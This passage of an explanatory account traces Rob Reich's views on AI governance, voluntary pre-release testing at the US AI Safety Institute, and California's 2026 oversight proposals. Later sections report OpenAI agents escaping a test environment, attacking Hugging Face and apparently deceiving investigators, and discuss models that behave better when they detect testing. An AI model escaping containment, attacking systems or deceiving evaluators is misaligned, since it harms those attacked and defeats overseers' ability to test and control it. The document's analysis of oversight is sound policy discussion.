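Reich's most practical suggestion was to work through the field's professional societies, such as those behind the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, where AI researchers earn their reputations. He said that fewer than a tenth of recent NeurIPS papers mentioned safety or security in their abstracts, and he urged researchers to run for the societies' boards. This could affect companies indirectly, because they compete hard for talented researchers, many of whom care what their peers think, and a firm with a bad name might find it harder to hire. A start-up whose staff don't care about academic standing would feel little pressure.

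Companies may also accept common rules to keep government from imposing its own. Parr's *An A.I. Code of Ethics* describes a dinner near Stanford at which Reich urged the industry to write its own code of ethics quickly, for its own survival as well as society's. Parr discusses film ratings alongside CRISPR. Hollywood studios have long rated their own films, partly to keep government from doing it, and AI companies could have the same motive if they believed that legislators would otherwise act. On this view, professional norms cannot replace law, because companies have little reason to agree on norms unless legislation is a real prospect.

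By 2025 Reich argued that law, too, depends on professional norms. A legislature could require digital watermarks, which identify AI-made content, but it lacks the expertise to write the technical standard. Unless engineers wrote that standard, he said, the law would be "functionally inert".

Developers would also have to agree on what to forbid, because a profession can hardly ostracize someone for publishing a model if many of its members would praise the same act. According to unwire.hk, Reich told Esquire that in the extreme case, releasing a model's code openly is like inviting people around the world to play with nuclear fuel. But many AI researchers consider sharing their work a duty, and Reich himself wants AI safety research to follow the norms of open science.

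### Lighter regulation and the precautionary principle

On 22 June 2023, Reich and Weinstein discussed *System Error* with Shane Tews and Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) at the institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. AEI published a blog post about the event in July, *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023), and released the recording as a podcast episode on 17 August, *Does Big Tech Need a Reboot?* (2023).

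The post mainly argues against the precautionary principle, which favours regulating a technology before any harm appears. It says people tend to notice dangers more than benefits, so they assume caution has no downside when delay may forfeit large benefits. It cites a McKinsey estimate that fully deployed AI could add $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, with almost all the long-term gains depending on early adoption. Several federal agencies were already working on AI rules. The post calls the criticism of the optimization mindset fair, but blames only "unthinking optimization", because efficiency also raises living standards.

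The McKinsey figure is little help in estimating what any particular rule would cost, because most rules would not stop deployment altogether. But the point about delay is a good one, because if Norvig's tutors worked, every year of waiting would hurt the children who most need them.

AEI's objection applies most directly to one of Reich's 2022 proposals, the algorithmic impact statement, which he modelled on environmental surveys for building projects. A developer would have to show that a system carried minimal risk of bias before anyone used it. Like the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The requirement is easier to defend for hiring software, where Amazon's experience had already shown the danger, than for every new model.

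In general, though, Reich did not firmly believe in precaution. According to the host's summary in the post, he and Weinstein were sceptical of calls to pause AI research and of arguments that AI threatens human existence. The summary doesn't show how seriously Reich took other dangers. Less than a year later he joined the US AI Safety Institute, whose focus was national security. At FAR.AI he called it "a feature, not a bug of democracy" that regulation lags behind the frontier, and said governments should not write rules before a technology has matured and spread. He described the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act as parts of an incremental approach.

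That position is hard to reconcile with his March 2023 essay, where he wrote that society could not "wait and see" what language models did and repair the damage later. The two positions are consistent if developers restrain themselves while the law catches up, but Reich had just described companies abandoning restraint as soon as they began to compete. Pupils who fail to learn to write in the meantime will also have left school before any law takes effect.

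## Testing and independent oversight of frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Reich took leave from Stanford in April 2024 to become a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute. In the Stanford Impact Labs interview *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*, he said many people thought governments had missed their chance to contain the problems of social media in the 2010s. Governments did not want to repeat that mistake with AI. He also said that even the experts who build AI models do not understand them well, and that companies were developing them entirely outside government's purview, which he thought might be a first for a frontier technology in the United States.

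Officials understood nuclear weapons and the early internet because the government had paid for their development, but they had to ask companies about AI. It is doubtful, though, that AI is historically unusual in having been developed without government money, since Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers also did without it.

### Voluntary access before release

In March 2025, two months after leaving the institute, Reich gave a fuller account of it at FAR.AI. In 2023 the Biden administration had persuaded the companies building frontier models to let the government test new ones before release. The testing was mainly about national security. Testers wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it could copy itself without human help.

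Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change" from its own budget. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join. Stanford lent him to the government under a law that lets outside institutions lend staff, and he joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost nothing. By the summer the institute had 20 to 25 staff.

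The institute's staff were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and run tests, and spread good practice at home and abroad. Reich thought the science badly needed work. Companies already did red teaming, in which people attack a model to find out how others might misuse it, but each company made up its own version. He compared the practice to throwing spaghetti at a wall. Officials can't compare two models if the developers tested them in different ways, so the institute wanted tests that other people could repeat. Abroad, its staff helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with ten government members. Reich's own job included bringing in universities, nonprofits and professional associations, so that the institute would not hear only from companies.

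Reich had not taken part in the negotiations with the companies, but he doubted they had been difficult. People inside the companies knew how quickly the models were improving and how others might misuse them. A company that let the government test its models could say it was not "grading [its] own homework", and it might be in a better legal position if something went badly wrong.

Reich worried about the same incentive, because a company could present the institute's tests as an endorsement. He and his colleagues repeatedly said that the institute was not a safety certification agency. It ran a narrow range of tests for specific dangers, and a model could pass them all and still do harm in ordinary use.

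Companies joined out of self-interest, which also limits what a voluntary scheme can do. A company that expects to do well has good reason to take part, but one that fears a bad result can delay or refuse access. *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, the slides for a class Reich and Sahami taught in early 2026, includes the complaint that the institute had "no direct testing mandate". The slides also quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

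In March 2025 Reich believed that no company had withdrawn and that most of the staff were still there. He mainly feared that the new Trump administration would accidentally wreck the institute by cutting probationary employees. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and kept it as the companies' contact for voluntary testing. Reich was therefore right to expect the national security work to survive a change of president. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) still described Washington's approach as mainly voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom, an opponent of President Trump, had a political reason to stress the point.

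### Why Reich says "governance"

At FAR.AI, Reich said he preferred "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy". "Policy" suggests only the laws and regulations that a government can enforce, while "governance" also covers professional norms. He thought laws and norms depended on each other, as in his example of watermarking. The term "governance" suited an institute that could not regulate anyone but could help engineers agree on how to test a model.

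He said less about what was wrong with "ethics", a word he had used for his own 2022 talk on a code of conduct. He probably objected that it draws attention to how a developer ought to behave and away from who can make the developer do it. "Governance" also has a weakness, because it covers both a company's voluntary promise and an act of Congress. A politician or an executive can therefore claim progress on governance when nobody has made a binding rule.

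### How far behind should the law be?

A participant at FAR.AI said a great deal might happen in the next five years and the government seemed radically unprepared. Reich agreed and said the rest of society was unprepared too. But he still defended letting the law lag behind technology, arguing that a technology should mature and spread first.

Reich and Sahami gave their students historical examples of regulation lagging behind technology. The first regular American railway carrier dates from 1827, and Congress first regulated railways in 1887. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the Federal Communications Commission was created in 1934. For aircraft, they dated the first commercial flight to 1908 and the Federal Aviation Administration to 1958. The 1958 date exaggerates the delay, because Congress had provided for licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft in 1926. More importantly,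 the examples show that delay is common, but they don't show that it is good. The best argument for delay is that legislators who act early have to guess what people will use a technology for, and may guess wrong.

By Reich's own test, it was nearly time to regulate AI. He told FAR.AI that the technology had reached something like the scale at which regulation makes sense, though its capabilities were still changing rapidly. According to the slides, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by December 2025.

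This sounds very different from the 2021 *Atlantic* essay, in which Reich, Sahami and Weinstein warned that democracy was losing its race with disruption. The two views are compatible if a short lag is useful, because it lets legislators see what a technology does, and a long one is dangerous, because it gives the leading companies the political influence that Weinstein had warned about. Reich did not say how long is too long. Congress had decades to learn from its mistakes with railways and telephones. If the participant was right about the next five years, legislators who waited for AI to mature would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

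### Small steps or a catastrophe

Reich told the same audience that policy changes in two ways. In the first, governments take a series of small steps, and he thought AI was two or three years into a policy window that might last a decade. In the second, a catastrophe forces politicians to be seen to act, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. "It's perverse to wish for a catastrophe, but nevertheless, we await one," he said. He thought too few people in AI safety were preparing for this, and urged them to have ambitious laws and regulations ready for several kinds of disaster.

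The advice is sensible, but the Patriot Act is an uncomfortable model. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it greatly expanded government surveillance. Whoever has a draft ready in a crisis has unusual power, and citizens have little time to object. Reich was speaking to AI safety researchers, and had said earlier in the talk that such groups usually turn out to have money from Open Philanthropy. If they wrote the emergency laws, donors would have a large indirect influence on public policy, which is what he objected to in *Just Giving*. Publishing the drafts early would reduce this problem by letting other people debate them before a crisis.

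An open policy window doesn't guarantee stricter rules. Reich and Sahami's list of events that followed its opening includes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which they associated with "AI accelerationism".

### National security and China

Someone watching the FAR.AI talk online asked whether it was wise to treat AI safety as a national security matter, and later suggested that this might be bad for users' privacy. Reich answered that in the mid-2010s, the people most worried about AI were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They talked about human extinction, which he considered politically naive. Later they spoke of catastrophic risk and showed security officials how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. "And it worked," he said, adding that he was describing the change, not endorsing it.

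Reich called the institute's narrow focus helpful, since a Trump administration had as much reason as a Biden one to worry about biological weapons. But it meant less attention to a problem he had raised in 2024, when he told Stanford Impact Labs that testers should ask whether a model would amplify bias and discrimination. The tests he described a year later were mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. Britain had meanwhile renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Reich considered little more than rebranding. The slides from 2026 quote a newspaper report that the British institute would drop its work on bias and free speech.

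Another participant asked whether Western governments should seek early access to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reich did not answer directly but discussed the international network, which did not include China. Its members could present it as an alliance of democracies committed to human rights, which would exclude China, or as a scientific body open to any government that wanted to share testing methods. They could also leave the matter vague. Reich leaned towards the scientific model. He wanted public bodies of experts with some protection from partisan politics, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. In 2021 he had put more weight on cooperation among democracies.

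A testing body needs its own statute to have the independence that Reich wanted. The Federal Reserve has one, along with its own income and governors who serve terms of up to 14 years. The institute had none of these, and within three months of Reich's talk the Commerce Department had changed the institute's name and mission.

### Who checks the companies

AI companies also offer assurances through their corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic has always had. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

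Reich discussed both companies' legal forms with Freeman and Diehl Martinez on their podcast *Pretrained*. The episode is undated but is probably from 2026, because its page calls him an associate director of Stanford HAI, a post he returned to that year. In their short description, the only published account of the episode, the hosts say he also criticised Silicon Valley's misuse of the phrase "democratizing AI". Companies usually use it to mean that more people can use AI. That falls short of democracy as Reich sees it, because people who use a model have no say in how the company builds it.

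The case for outside checks became more urgent in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, published on 22 September, reports on a panel where Reich discussed the attack with two Stanford colleagues, the computer scientist Diyi Yang and the physicist Surya Ganguli.

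Yang said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to meet an objective, but was struck by the scale and complexity of the agents' cooperation. Ganguli thought that groups of models might behave in ways no one could predict from studying a single model, and that the science of such groups was only beginning. Reich was less troubled by the coordination than by the apparently deliberate deception that outside investigators had reported. Since nobody had a mature science for explaining how frontier models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

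Deception matters so much because it undermines testing. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a good score may be weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Independent evaluators can correct for a company's interest in a good result, but a model could deceive them as easily as it could deceive the company's own staff. Reliable testing therefore requires better methods of measurement as well as independence.

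Reich made the second point in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group* (Pinney, 2026), an interview with the student newspaper. He said that an escape-proof test environment would be a "band-aid", and that it would be better to speed up the science of measuring AI and give policymakers better tools for understanding it. He expected such incidents to become more common as people used agents at work and in their private lives. A sealed test environment can't help there, because an agent that books travel or writes code has to act in the outside world. Containment is still more useful than "band-aid" suggests, since researchers need somewhere safe to study a dangerous agent before they can measure it.

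Some people in the industry wanted to slow development while that science caught up. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The usual objection is that China would continue if America slowed down alone. In response, the article proposes that both countries give auditors full access to their major AI companies. The HAI panelists also thought commercial and international competition made slowing down difficult. Their proposals included independent testing, more transparency, safer design and public oversight.

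On 9 November, Reich interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, before about 200 people at Stanford. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon wanted governments to limit training to 5 percent of the computing power used for AI. He also called political activism "kind of cringe". Reich asked, "You’d prefer a benevolent technocrat in charge to solve all the problems?" Coxon replied, "Yeah, ideally," but said activism seemed necessary. Reich had heard much the same preference at the dinner about founding a new state, from people who, unlike Coxon, wanted faster progress.

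### California

California was already regulating frontier AI by then. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it requires transparency from developers and reports of critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on updating the law. Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, wrote a paper advising the department on how to implement the transparency requirements. Stanford HAI dates the paper 25 September without a year, but it must be from 2026 because Newsom had not yet signed the law on 25 September 2025.

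The events of that summer led Newsom to go further, and on 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to draft new safety rules. His order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Five days later he named Reich as one of four advisers (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). The others were Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the former Twitter executive Jason Goldman. One proposal before them was to place independent inspectors inside AI companies.

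Reich defended action by a single state in his interview with Pinney, calling states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out different policies. Railways are a better precedent for state action than for delay. Illinois and other Midwestern states regulated railway rates in the 1870s, and Congress stepped in only after the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate interstate traffic. But California is an unusual test case, because many leading AI companies are there and a rule that changes how they build models affects users everywhere. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise expect California's choices to matter across the country and abroad.

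California published its recommendations on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency developed them in consultation with the four advisers and the state's emergency services office, so no single proposal can safely be credited to Reich. He endorsed the effort, and in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he says that the staff cafeteria at a leading AI company gets more oversight than the company's models. This is a fair comparison of inspections, because a health inspector can enter a kitchen and close it, while SB 53 relies mainly on what companies disclose.

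The agency wants the state to set minimum standards for all AI developers and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The government could also limit the use of AI to design AI.

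Several of the recommendations aim to make testing more independent, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The agency suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, rather than letting companies choose their own. This would go much further than the scheme Reich had worked under in Washington, which companies could decline to join.

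The shutdown power is harder to design. In October, Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The November recommendations address part of this objection by letting state officials order a shutdown in an emergency if a company refuses to contain its own system. The officials would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, perhaps within hours and with evidence mostly from the company. An order to the company would also not affect copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

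None of the recommendations had become law by early December 2026. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly after taking office in January.
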